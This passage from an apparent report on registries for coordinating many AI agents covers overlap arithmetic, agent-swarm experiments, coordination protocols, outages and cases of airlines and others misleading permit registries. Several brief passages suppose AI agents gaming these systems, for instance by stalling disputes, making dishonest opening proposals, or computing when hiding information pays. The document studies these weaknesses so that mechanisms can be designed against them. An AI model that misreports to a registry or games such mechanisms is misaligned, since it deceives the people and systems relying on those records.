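Suppose n agents each work on k items, picked at random from m. For any two agents, each of the second agent's items has a k/m chance of also being one of the first agent's, so the two overlap with a probability of about k²/m, provided that k² is much smaller than m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of agents, or roughly n²/2, so about n²k²/(2m) pairs should overlap.

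If each agent touches 3 of 100,000 files, a team of 100 has on average 0.45 pairs of agents that touch the same file, and a team of 1,000 has 45, so ten times as many agents produce a hundred times as many overlaps. A team of 10,000 would have about 4,500 overlapping pairs, and a typical agent would overlap with about one other.

Real agents don't choose at random, which usually increases overlap. For a team of 16, the formula predicts about 0.01 overlapping pairs, but when the compiler agents reached the Linux kernel, all 120 pairs were working on the same bug. A single popular file can also cause most of the overlap. If 100 agents in a team of 1,000 have to edit the same list of settings, that file alone creates 4,950 overlapping pairs.

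Dividing the work among teams reduces overlap substantially only when the teams are very small. Suppose a lead splits the 1,000 agents into ten teams of 100 and gives each team 10,000 of the files. Each team has far fewer pairs of agents, but each pair is more likely to overlap because it works within a smaller set of files. There are about 4.5 overlapping pairs per team, or 45 in total, the same as before. The only gain is that each team can deal with its own conflicts. With 500 teams of two, the total falls to 22.5, and when every agent has its own files, it falls to zero.

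Smaller tasks help too, because k is squared in the formula. If each agent touches one file instead of three, the 45 overlapping pairs become 5. Prove2Me combines both methods by giving every proof a separate file. Another option is to record likely conflicts in advance. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes Intent, an open-source system whose task graph marks which tasks block each other and which conflict. A scheduler could use these marks to avoid starting two conflicting tasks at the same time.

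Cursor got past 20 agents by dividing the work between planners and workers. Planner agents split the goal into tasks and can appoint other planners for parts of it. Worker agents each complete one task and don't talk to each other. Hundreds of workers built a web browser this way, making about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak. By contrast, large groups of older models in Anthropic's game project abandoned most of their changes because of merge conflicts.

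Cursor also had to remove some of its own controls. It had added an agent to check and merge the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers then had to wait for it. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also slowed the work, because many agents could try to fix the same typo and get in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and fix them before a release.

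*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that Git's locks are too coarse for hundreds of agents, so Cursor built its own version control system, which peaks at about 1,000 commits a second. At that speed, two planners working without information about each other would design the same feature in different ways. A registry of files wouldn't detect this conflict if the planners never touched the same file.

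### When the agents have different owners

All of these large teams belonged to one company, which could appoint a lead and settle any dispute. Coordination is harder when the agents have several owners. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent. Two designs from April 2026 are meant to replace the authority that a single owner provides.

MPAC gives agents a formal way to disagree. When the coordinator reports an overlap, each agent can accept or dispute it. Either side can then refer the dispute to an arbiter, who may be a person. An agent can't declare itself the arbiter, because the coordinator grants only the roles that the group's rules allow. If no decision arrives in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files so that nobody can change them. This protects the files, but it also lets an agent delay a rival for a while by refusing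 to settle.

Qian and colleagues tried MPAC in seven live scenarios, typically with two or three Claude agents. In one, the agents of a father, a mother and a child planned a five-day holiday and had to reconcile camping with a boutique hotel. In another, three agents reviewed a software change. In the only run of this comparison, the review took 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds when the agents worked one after another and waited for a human to pass messages between them. Much of the time saved came from letting the agents work simultaneously, which a shared database would also allow, so the result doesn't show that MPAC is faster than a simpler registry.

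The developers also wrote 66 tests that try to get around the rules, for example by leaving out an optional field to bypass a freeze. But the protocol depends on one coordinator that everyone trusts, and it finds overlaps by comparing the lists of files that agents declare. Qian and colleagues leave a full treatment of dishonest participants to future work.

The power-grid framework from Poudel and colleagues deals with agents that want different settings for the same equipment. The agents reveal only their proposals, not their objectives. In the version that uses a fixed formula, a program takes a weighted average of the proposals, and the agents respond with new ones. Every weight starts at 1. An agent then gains influence by moving closer to the average, because its weight becomes the distance from its opening proposal to the latest average, divided by the distance from its current proposal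 to that average.

Suppose two agents propose 0 and 12 for the output of one battery, so the average is 6. The first agent then moves to 3. This halves its distance from the average, so its weight rises to 2. The new average is (2 × 3 + 1 × 12) / 3, which is still 6. With equal weights, the average would have moved to 7.5, further from what the first agent wanted, because it compromised. With several devices, each agent can concede on those it cares about least. In the trials, the agent that wanted low costs conceded on diesel power but held firm on the batteries.

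However, the formula has no check on whether the opening proposal is honest. If the first agent had opened at −6, asking to charge the battery when it wanted 0, the average would have started at 3. It would have stayed at 3 after the agent pretended to concede by moving to 0, giving half the honest result.

In their simulation, which had seven devices and used one hour of artificial data, Poudel and colleagues scored each agent's outcome from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best:

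| Method | Low-cost agent | Reserves agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediating agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct bargaining wasted the least, but its results varied more from trial to trial and divided the sacrifices less evenly than those of the more structured methods. All three methods beat the midpoint, but the test covered only two agents and one hour of data, so it is weak evidence of how the formula would behave with hundreds of participants.

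Prove2Me has gone further in real use, because anyone with an agent can join. The four completed projects that Chen and colleagues list had up to nine agents and three human contributors. Strangers can work together because Lean rejects a faulty proof no matter who sends it. Chen and colleagues still expect malicious submissions and suggest a reputation system might help. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking most of what agents tell a registry, such as how urgent a job is or how long it will take.

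## How can a registry fail when everyone reports honestly?

A registry can fail even if every report is true. Some people never consult it, and those who do depend on a service that can break down or close. A registry also can't compute the best plan for a large crowd, its records can expose business secrets, and whoever runs it can favour their own agents.

### Diggers who never call

People often skip the registry for excavation work. In the United States, anyone planning to dig should first contact a free notice service, usually by dialling 811. A call centre records the location on a ticket and alerts every company that may have pipes or cables there. Each company then sends a worker, called a locator, to mark its lines on the ground. The excavator waits for the marks before digging and has to apply again if the ticket expires. As with the drone index, the centre identifies who needs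 to hear from whom, and the companies keep the detailed maps.

BSM Magazine's *CGA Applauds NULCA Paper on Utility Damages* quotes an analysis by the locators' trade association, according to which the service's designers planned for fewer than a million requests a year. The service now receives more than 43.5 million and sends companies nearly 265 million messages about them.

The Common Ground Alliance, which works to prevent damage to buried lines, collected 221,717 damage reports from the US and Canada in 2025. Its damage index, set at 100 for 2022, rose from a low of 94 in 2023 to 102, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025*. The alliance estimates that the damage costs the US economy $83.2 billion a year, according to Water Online's *New Report* (2026). That is nearly three times a 2019 estimate, partly because the new figure counts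 more of the disruption to businesses and communities.

The largest single cause was failure to contact the service, which accounted for 22.3% of cases, or about 49,000. An excavator who followed every rule could still hit a line, because locators mistakenly left lines unmarked in 14.2% of cases and marked them in the wrong place in another 9.2%. Together, these locator errors caused slightly more damage than not contacting the service.

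Wrong records are blamed much less often. In 2024, 2.16% of damage was to lines left unmarked because of incorrect records or maps, according to Compact Equipment's *CGA Releases 2024 DIRT Report Findings, Highlights Need for Industry Improvements*. The true share may be higher. In Washington State, 52 damage reports for 2025 gave the records as the cause, but another 426 gave the cause as "not listed", often without a comment, according to Washington UTC's *2025 End of Year Dirt Analysis Report* (2026). Some damage blamed on locators may also have happened because they followed a bad map. Emanuel Paris told a US House committee that better maps would help locators work faster and more accurately.

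Slow answers may discourage people from giving notice. An excavator who gives notice has a 38% chance of starting late because some companies haven't fully responded, according to figures in Heavy Equipment Guide. Fines encourage people to give notice anyway. The Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility regulator, counted 1,095,077 tickets and 3,804 violations in 2025 and imposed $2,882,350 in penalties, an average of about $758 per violation. A contractor with an idle crew might risk a fine of that size.

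A registry for AI agents can do better than fines if it is binding and no agent can bypass it. Excavators guard against wrong records by potholing, which means digging a small test hole to see where a buried line is. An agent can similarly read the current state of a file or machine just before changing it, instead of trusting the registry's entry.

### When the registry goes down

Suppose a registry keeps one copy of its record in London and another in New York, and the link between them fails. Agent A asks the London copy for the last free test machine. If London grants the request, New York may grant the same machine to agent B a second later. If London refuses, A sits idle even if nobody else wanted the machine. London can't receive information about requests in New York until the link returns, so better software can't remove this choice. Computer scientists call this the CAP theorem.

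More copies reduce the harm. With five, the registry can require three to agree to every grant. If a fault splits them into groups of three and two, the larger group can safely continue because the smaller one has too few copies to approve a grant. But users who can contact only the smaller group still get refusals.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, suffered a long outage of this kind in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the programs that update the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. One program checked that its list of addresses was newer than the current one, but then ran into long delays, during which a second program installed a much newer list. The first program then overwrote the newer list with its old one, because its check was out of date. The second program's clean-up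 routine deleted the old list, which left the database with no address.

A stalled agent whose lease has expired can make the same mistake, and the remedy is again to compare version numbers at the moment of each write.

Programs had trouble reaching the database for nearly three hours. One of them manages AWS's physical servers by holding a lease on each and checking it every few minutes. Those checks needed the database, so the leases began to expire. Customers' existing machines kept running normally, but AWS would not start new ones on servers without a lease. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, though updates between regions were delayed. A registry that relied on such a delayed copy might grant an agent a resource that another agent already held.

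The database was back by 2:40 a.m., but AWS could not start new machines normally until 1:50 p.m. The lease program had so many servers to handle that leases timed out before it finished setting them up, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted the lease program's machines to clear the queue, then had to work through a backlog of network settings.

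A registry for agents could get stuck in the same way. Suppose 100,000 agents request new leases when the registry comes back online, it handles 100 requests a second, and each agent gives up after five minutes and sends a new request. In those five minutes, the registry serves 30,000 agents. The other 70,000 then send new requests, but their old ones are still in the queue, and the registry will waste nearly 12 minutes answering them. It should discard expired requests without processing them and tell each agent when to try again.

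Airlines also take far longer to recover than the systems they depend on. On 13 November 2026, a network update brought down US air traffic systems and halted departures nationwide for about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). Airlines cancelled nearly 10,000 flights that day, according to The Irish Times' *US air travel slowly recovers after longest nationwide shutdown since 2001* (2026). Bilin Lin's *Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore* (2026) reports that the total had reached nearly 18,000 three days later.

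A backup that runs the same software as the main system can fail on the same input. In August 2023, an airline filed a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that included the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how the British system mistook this for Deauville in France, which has the same code. The flight therefore appeared to leave British airspace before entering it, and the system shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup took over, read the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

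Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the system typically processed 800 in a busy hour. The failure affected more than 700,000 people but caused no reported safety incidents. A registry would avoid this kind of failure if it set aside a claim it could not process for a human to review and continued processing the rest.

### When the operator leaves

A registry can also close while it is working well. Google stopped taking new customers for its spectrum access system in June 2026 and will shut it down on 10 June 2027. Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System has been deprecated* says the company wants its engineers to work on other products. Customers have to choose another administrator, export their network data and device settings, move their radios to the new system and then deregister them from Google's.

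They can do this because the band's registry is federated. Fierce Network's *Google exits CBRS SAS administration business* names five remaining administrators, which already receive Google's grant records in the nightly exchange. If Google had run the only registry, every radio in the band would have to stop transmitting soon after that registry closed.

Moving still has drawbacks. A radio near a radar protection area goes back on the move list for a day, and an owner who is slow to cancel the old registration could lose service in the nightly check for double approvals. *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports Federated Wireless's warning that a last-minute rush could disrupt broadband and industrial networks. Federated stands to gain customers from the closure, but its advice to move early is sensible.

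AI agents would have less trouble replacing their grants, since most would expire within minutes. An agent's verified identity and record of conduct would be harder to rebuild. Users of a registry should be able to move both to a competitor, and a year's notice, such as Google gave, would give them time to do it.

### The best plan is too hard to find

Registries usually look for a workable plan rather than the best one, because finding the best can take too long. Computer scientists study this problem as multi-agent path finding. Each agent has to get from one point in a network to another. At each time step it moves to a neighbouring point or waits, and two agents can't be at the same point at once. The best plan can mean the one in which the last agent arrives earliest or the one with the smallest total travel time.

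Both versions are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for either would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. A logic puzzle from that family shows why. It consists of a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and asks whether any choice of true and false for the letters meets every condition. Anyone can turn this puzzle into a traffic problem:

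1. For each letter, create an agent with two equally short routes to its destination. The upper route means the letter is true, and the lower route means it is false.
2. For each condition, create an agent with three equally short routes, one for each part of the condition. The route for "x is true" crosses x's lower route at the exact moment when agent x would be there. Each crossing has a point of its own.
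3. If agent x takes the upper route, the crossing is free. If it takes the lower one, the condition's agent has to use one of its other two routes or arrive late.
4. Every agent can arrive without delay only if each condition's agent has at least one free route, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution.

A program that always found the best traffic plan would therefore solve every such puzzle. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 letters give about a million combinations and 50 give about a quadrillion.

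The problem is NP-hard even on networks that can be drawn flat without any lines crossing, according to *A Summary of Adaptation of Techniques from Search-based Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018). *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Capacity Constraints* (2019) extends the result to places that can hold several agents at once, such as a sector of airspace. *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard* (2026) shows that even when any agent may take any destination, minimising the total time is NP-hard if agents stay where they finish.

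Finding some workable plan is much easier. Surynek (2019) notes in *On the Tour Towards DPLL(MAPF) and Beyond* that the worst-case time for most practical methods grows with the cube of the number of points on the map, so ten times as many points may take a thousand times as long.

A faster planning method can produce a worse plan. *Optimal Unlabeled Pebble Motion on Trees* (2026) includes an example with two interchangeable agents. In the best plan, each reaches a destination in three steps, for a total of six. The paper's fast method sends one agent to the farther destination while the other waits, so both take four steps and the total is eight.

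First come, first served is simpler still, because it never reconsiders an earlier plan. Suppose a corridor holds one drone at a time, and an operator books it for a 30-minute survey at noon. A moment later, six operators ask to make five-minute deliveries through it, also at noon. The deliveries wait 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55 minutes, a total of 255. If they had gone first, they would have waited a total of 75 minutes and the survey 30, or 105 altogether.

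The rule can also fail to find any workable plan when one exists. When A's destination is halfway along a single-lane tunnel that B has to drive through, both can arrive if B goes first. But if A plans first and parks, B can never get past.

Working registries mostly accept such losses. Drone suppliers look for a free route for one flight at a time. Spectrum systems, which solve a different problem, stop issuing new grants for three hours each night while they recalculate. A registry for AI agents could grant claims in order of arrival and, when idle, look for swaps that both holders would accept. The machines the agents share may run short of computing power before the registry does. Anthropic found that teams of 100 agents overwhelmed the machines they shared.

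### What claims reveal

A claim can reveal plans that its owner would rather keep private. Drone suppliers fetch the details of one another's flights when they plan in the same area, so a company could count a rival's deliveries in a suburb or notice its test flights over a new town. Similarly, if a bank's AI agent reserves time on a database of one company's accounts, other users of the registry might guess that one of the bank's clients is planning to take over that company.

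Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility*, designed an auction that lets an operator keep one of these secrets, the value it places on each flight:

1. A service provider divides the airspace into sectors, each with a limit on the number of drones at any time. It gives every drone a budget of "air credits", an artificial currency.
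2. It announces a price for each sector at each time.
3. Each operator's software privately weighs the possible routes against their prices and replies with the airspace it wants.
4. The provider raises prices where demand exceeds the limit and lowers them where there is room. It repeats this until demand roughly matches capacity.
5. The results may include fractions, such as 0.7 of a route. The provider ranks the drones by the share each received of its favourite route, and lets them choose whole routes in that order until sectors fill up.

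Suppose a sector has room for one drone at noon, and two operators want the slot, one for a medicine drone and one for a parcel drone. Waiting for the next slot would cost the medicine operator the equivalent of 80 credits and the parcel operator only 10. Once the noon slot costs more than 10 credits, the parcel operator prefers to wait and save its credits for another auction. Neither operator has to say what a delay would cost, although a provider that saw the parcel operator switch slots could make a good guess.

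Maheshwari and colleagues tested the new auction on 177 simulated deliveries over Toulouse. With the limits set at half of what the drones needed, 35 drones never got a route, compared with 43 and 70 under two other auctions. With the limits at 60%, every drone got a route under the new auction and one of the others. The test didn't include a planner that knew every operator's valuations, so it didn't measure how much efficiency the auction loses by keeping them secret.

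The design also has more obvious drawbacks. Prices settled after 8 rounds of messages when the airspace had room for all the traffic, but took more rounds as it became crowded. Auctions ran every seven and a half minutes, so a drone that had just missed one could wait longer than the five minutes an average flight to a customer took. The design also assumes a single provider, perfect communication and software that follows the procedure honestly.

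Operators don't see one another's routes, but the provider sees where each drone can fly and which route its operator prefers. A rival that ran the auction would therefore know much of what the operators wanted to hide.

### Who runs the registry?

A provider that ran this auction would also set the budgets. Maheshwari and colleagues let it give more credits to emergency flights, but it could use the same power to favor its own fleet. The auction hides operators' requests from one another, which protects their privacy but would also make such favoritism hard to prove.

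A registry's operator can favour its own agents without falsifying any entries. Suppose a company runs a registry of computing time and also has agents that use the registry. When a machine becomes free, the company could tell its own agents a second before everyone else. Its agents would always be first in the queue, and the record would show a correct first-come allocation. The company could also read a rival's claims to learn what the rival was working on.

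One operator can easily come to dominate, as the radio band shows. Federated Wireless already serves most of the radios and will soon have one fewer competitor. Neither Neenan nor Fierce Network accuses the company of favouring anyone, but a customer who suspected unfair treatment would have fewer operators to switch to.

The band's nightly calculation offers some protection, because an administrator that gave its own customers too much power would get different results from the others. The drone index protects users by only checking version codes, which leaves its hosts little to decide.

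A central registry has no peers to repeat its calculations. It could announce free resources to everyone at once and give every claimant a signed, timestamped receipt to make queue-jumping easier to prove. A stricter rule would bar the operator from running agents that use the registry. That would remove the main motive for bias, although the operator could still favour a large customer.

### Central, federated or no registry?

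The five problems affect each design differently:

| Problem | One central registry | Federated registry | No registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors who never register | They go unseen unless the resource itself blocks them | The same, and every operator has to apply the block | Every agent has to detect the others for itself |
| Loss of the service | All users lose new grants, and a closure strands everyone | Users of one operator lose new grants, but they can move to another | There is no service to lose, but agents that can't reach each other can't agree |
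| Computation | It can plan for everyone together, though not perfectly | Operators must repeat a common calculation or settle for a simple rule | Each negotiation is small, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents |
| Secrecy | One operator sees every claim | Competing operators see some of each other's claims | Agents reveal their plans to those they negotiate with |
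| Power | The operator can favour its own agents | Operators can check one another | No operator has control, but a stubborn or powerful agent may get its way |

Federation's advantages depend on having several operators of reasonable size. If one operator serves more than four-fifths of users, its failure would be almost as harmful as a central registry's, and the smaller operators might not have the capacity to take on its users.

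## What happened when participants misled permit and slot registries?

Airlines, governments, radio users and programmers have misled registries they depended on. Some entered false information, some didn't report changes to their plans, and some used resources they didn't need to avoid losing them.

| What a participant can misreport | Example |
|---|---|
| Need | Governments file plans for far more satellites than companies are likely to launch |
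| Value | An airline could exaggerate what a delay to one of its flights would cost |
| Urgency | A drone operator could call an ordinary delivery an emergency |
| Location | Radio users registered transmitters in the Atlantic Ocean and in empty fields |
| Timing | Airlines hid mechanical delays |
| Identity | Radio users gave contact names such as "John Doe" |
| Whether a grant is still in use | Airlines held landing slots for flights they had cancelled |

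The examples for value and urgency are hypothetical, because US air traffic managers don't ask airlines what a delay would cost and the drone operators' priority levels date only from 2026. The other five examples come from real registries.

### Why airlines hid their delays

When bad weather is about to reduce the number of planes that can land at an airport, the FAA starts a ground delay programme. It gives each incoming flight a later landing slot and holds the plane at its departure airport until it is time to leave.

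Until the late 1990s, the FAA assigned these slots with a procedure called Grover-Jack. It ranked flights by the earliest time they could depart, which the FAA knew only from the airlines' own reports (Schummer and Vohra, *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, 2013).

Suppose an airport normally lands one flight a minute, but bad weather cuts that to one every two minutes from noon. A flight due at 12:20 has 20 others ahead of it, so it gets a 12:40 slot. Then a mechanical fault makes the flight 20 minutes late. If the airline doesn't report the fault, the flight keeps its slot and arrives just in time to use it. If the airline does report it, the procedure treats the flight as due at 12:40 and puts it behind 40 others, so it lands at 13:20, 40 minutes later than if the airline had said nothing. People in the industry called this the double penalty, because the flight waited once for the repair and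 again for the weather.

Airlines had a similar reason to withhold cancellations. A cancelled flight had no departure time to rank, so an airline that announced a cancellation too early could lose the slot. If it kept quiet, it could use the slot for another of its flights. When it had no other flight ready, the slot went unused, according to Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last?* (2012). Airports therefore wasted landing slots when slots were scarcest.

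Officials knew about the problem. In a 1996 memo quoted by Schummer and Vohra, the US Department of Transportation asked whether the system could detect an airline that "sits on a slot" and take the slot away. The department also raised the possibility that airlines would invent extra flights to hold places in the queue.

### Rationing by schedule and compression

The FAA began using new rules at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998, after developing them with the airlines and outside researchers. It now assigns slots by the published timetable, a method called ration-by-schedule. Flights keep their original order, and the FAA spaces them further apart. The flight due at 12:20 gets the 12:40 slot whether or not its airline reports the fault.

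An airline also keeps the slot of a flight it has cancelled. Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000), in *Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*, describe a consensus that each airline implicitly owns the landing capacity it has in the timetable. This removed the penalty for honesty, but gave an airline no reason to release a slot it couldn't use. A second procedure, called compression, provides one:

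1. The FAA takes the earliest empty slot.
2. If the airline that owns the slot has a later flight that could use it, that flight moves up.
3. If not, the next flight of any airline that could use the slot moves up, and the owner receives the slot which that flight has left.
4. The FAA repeats these steps with the newly empty slot. When no flight can use it, the FAA goes on to the next empty one.

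Suppose flights A1, B1, C1 and A2 hold slots 1 to 4, in that order, and airline A cancels A1. Its other flight, A2, cannot arrive before slot 2.

| Slot | Original holder | After the cancellation | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Empty, owned by A | B1 |
| 2 | B1 | B1 | A2 |
| 3 | C1 | C1 | C1 |
| 4 | A2 | A2 | Empty, owned by A |

Airline A can't use slot 1, but flight B1 can, so B1 moves up and airline A gets slot 2 in exchange. Flight A2 then moves from slot 4 to slot 2. If airline A had hidden the cancellation, slot 1 would have gone unused and A2 would still be in slot 4. Airline B also gains, and airline C loses nothing.

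The FAA usually runs compression about once an hour during a programme. A flight that joins late gets the average delay of the others due in the same 15 minutes, plus any wait for a reserve slot, according to *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, a guide from the business aviation association NBAA. An operator therefore can't get ahead of other flights by filing late.

### What improved

In *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*, Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000) measured how much earlier the FAA learned of cancellations because of the airlines' new messages. On average, it learned of a cancellation 48 minutes before the flight's scheduled departure, 77 minutes earlier than it would have learned of the same cancellations without the messages (29 minutes after scheduled departure).

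The comparison favors the old system because it assumes that the FAA would have written off a missing flight at its scheduled departure time. Experts thought a two-hour wait was more realistic, which would make the gain 93 minutes. Some of the gain must have come from easier reporting rather than better incentives, because airlines could previously report a cancellation only by telephone or by substituting another flight.

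The airlines' departure forecasts improved less. Between January 1998 and June 1999, the average error on days with a ground delay programme fell from 28.8 to 26.0 minutes at San Francisco and from 25.5 to 22.3 minutes at Newark. Errors had begun falling before the new rules took effect, although the airlines had already been sending better data for several months.

Compression had a clearer effect on delays. The FAA ran it 1,385 times at 21 airports in the first 18 months of its use. It cut the delay assigned to flights by an average of 12.7%, ranging from 7.5% in Atlanta to 18.2% in Boston, and removed about 3.2 million minutes of planned delay. Ball and colleagues estimated that airlines could have saved half of that under the old system by rearranging their own flights. The other half, which they valued at nearly $40 million, required exchanges between airlines. They had not checked how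 much of the saving was later lost when planes had to circle near the airport.

### What airlines can still gain by lying

Schummer and Vohra proved that an airline can't gain under compression by misstating when its flights can arrive. If it gives too late a time, the flight lands no earlier than it would have anyway. If it gives too early a time, the only possible change is that the flight gets a slot it can't reach.

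An airline can sometimes still benefit from hiding a cancellation. In an example adapted from their paper, airline A has cancelled the flights in slots 1 and 3, and airline B has cancelled the one in slot 2. Of the four remaining flights, B3 could use any slot, C2 could use slot 2 or later, and A3 and B2 could use slot 4 or later.

| Slot | Before compression | If A reports both cancellations | If A hides the first |
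|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty, owned by A | B3 | Wasted |
| 2 | Empty, owned by B | C2 | B3 |
| 3 | Empty, owned by A | Empty | C2 |
| 4 | C2 | B2 | A3 |
| 5 | B2 | A3 | B2 |
| 6 | A3 | Empty | Empty |
| 7 | B3 | Empty | Empty |

If airline A is honest, B3 takes slot 1 and airline A receives slot 7 in exchange, which is useless because A3 already has a better one. If airline A pretends its first flight is still coming, B3 has to use airline B's own slot 2. C2 then takes slot 3 from airline A, which receives slot 4 in exchange and moves A3 into it. A3 lands one slot earlier than it would have if airline A had been honest, and the other three flights each land one slot later.

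Schummer told Kellogg Insight that an airline would have to run the calculations to find such an opportunity, and that the FAA would eventually notice that the plane had never taken off. These obstacles are probably enough to deter an airline with a few dozen flights and a reputation to protect. AI agents could easily run the calculations for every claim, so they would find more of these opportunities.

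A different rule could remove this temptation, but not every temptation at once. Schummer and Abizada (2017), in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*, considered rules that carry out every exchange that would help some airlines without hurting any, and that leave no airline worse off than it started. They proved that an airline can manipulate any such rule by delaying a flight on purpose, by lying about what delays cost, or by hiding an empty slot. In each exchange, an airline gives up some slots to get another airline's, and it can lie to get better terms.

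The FAA avoids lies about cost by not asking for costs, so it misses some exchanges that would have helped everyone involved. Schummer and Abizada designed a rule that also doesn't ask for costs, and under it an airline never gains by postponing a cancellation. But an airline could still gain by delaying a flight on purpose. This is consistent with the earlier proof about arrival times because the two define a gain differently. The earlier proof counts an airline as better off only if none of its flights lands later. Schummer and Abizada also allow an airline to be better off when it accepts a delay to a small plane in return for an earlier slot for a full one.

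The FAA has since had a similar problem with routes. Its Collaborative Trajectory Options Program lets airlines submit alternative routes for a flight. *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (Estes and Ball, 2019) found that the design can discourage airlines from disclosing those options accurately.

### Flying to keep a slot

Airlines also hold landing slots at crowded airports for whole seasons. In the European Union and many other places, an airline normally keeps a slot for the next year if it uses the slot at least 80% of the time. This rule is meant to stop airlines from hoarding slots, but it gives them a reason to run flights with few passengers.

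Suppose an airline has a weekly slot in a 30-week season. It must use the slot 24 times to keep it, but only 20 of the flights would cover their costs. If keeping the slot is worth more than the losses on four nearly empty flights, the airline will fly them. The airport's records will then be accurate, but they will make it look as if the airline needs the slot more than it does.

The pandemic made this much worse. Some airlines flew nearly empty planes in early 2020 to protect their slots, and the EU suspended the rule that March, later restoring it with a lower threshold. In December 2021, Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, said the group would have to make 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots. The European Commission replied that its rules didn't require empty flights, since airlines then needed to use only half their slots and could ask for exemptions. Lufthansa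 wanted looser rules, so its figure may be high. A lower threshold reduces pointless flights, but it also lets an airline keep a slot that it leaves empty half the time.

### Programs that pretended to be busy

Computer users have responded to a similar rule in the same way. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011), a paper on sharing computing clusters, describes a search company that gave users their own machines if they could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Some users added loops to their programs just to keep the processor busy. The company wanted to reserve machines for people with a lot of work, but it measured processor activity, which users could increase without doing any useful work.

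The same paper describes users who disguised one kind of work as another. Their cluster processed data with "map" tasks, which each handled one piece of the data, and "reduce" tasks, which combined the results. It had separate quotas for the two kinds of task. When users discovered that map slots were scarce, they wrote programs that did the map work inside reduce tasks.

These users had real work to do, and the quotas kept them from using idle capacity. Later versions of Hadoop, the software that many such clusters ran, dropped the fixed division between map and reduce slots, so users had nothing to gain from the wrong label. The search company's problem would have needed a different remedy, because its users were occupying machines that others could have used.

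### Satellites on paper

Governments file their satellite operators' plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that keeps the worldwide record of satellite frequencies. Operators with later filings generally have to coordinate with those that have earlier ones. A filing costs far less than a satellite, so governments have good reason to file early and to request more satellites than their companies will launch.

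In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites. Advanced Television's *China wants 200,000 satellites* (2026) reports that two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 each. Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, reports that the institute behind both was registered in China only on 30 December and has no website. Rwanda had filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, although CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called the two Chinese constellations the largest on record.

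In June, Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) reported that between 1,300 and 1,900 Chinese-made satellites were in orbit, so China had asked for at least 128 times as many as it had. The 244,000 may include the December filings. IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* notes that the FCC, by comparison, authorised 7,500 more satellites for the internet service Starlink at about the time of the first filings.

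Critics and defenders of the December filings agree that they are not a launch schedule. In the critical legal commentary *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, Grey (2026) argues that the filings are too large to be a near-term plan. An expert quoted by Copernical defended the filings, but said that not every satellite would necessarily reach orbit and that the filings left regulatory room for growth. Both views are consistent with everyone having followed the rules, since a government can honestly file for the largest constellation it might one day want.

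The ITU tries to limit such filings with deadlines. An operator has seven years to bring its first satellite into use. Since 2019, large constellations in the main broadband bands have also had to meet launch milestones over the following seven years. For CTC-1, the timetable would be:

| Deadline | Share of the constellation | Satellites in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | First satellite | 1 |
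| End of 2034 | 10% | 9,672 |
| End of 2037 | 50% | 48,357 |
| End of 2039 | 100% | 96,714 |

If an operator misses a milestone, the ITU reduces its filing in proportion. For example, an operator with 500 satellites at the 10% deadline could keep a filing for up to 5,000.

The milestones eventually remove unused claims, but they do little to discourage large ones. An operator that wants 5,000 satellites loses nothing by filing for 96,714, because it can launch 500 by the end of 2034 and still keep a claim to 5,000. Later applicants, however, must take the larger number into account for nine years. A fee or deposit for each satellite would make an inflated filing expensive from the start.

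### False entries in the white-space databases

The FCC allows radios to use vacant local television channels, known as white space. The radios must first get a list of free channels from a database, much as in the 3.5 GHz band. A fixed radio must register its position, its serial number and a contact person. Some portable devices get their lists from a fixed radio, so an error in that radio's position can make their lists wrong too.

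In March 2015, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) asked the FCC to suspend the databases. Its *Emergency Motion for Suspension of Operations and Petition for Rulemaking* (2015) says that NAB had examined the records ten times in under a year, and that at times more than a third of fixed radios had clearly wrong locations. One was listed in the Atlantic, about 500 miles off Cameroon. More than 20 were listed at a water tower in Indiana, all two metres above the ground.

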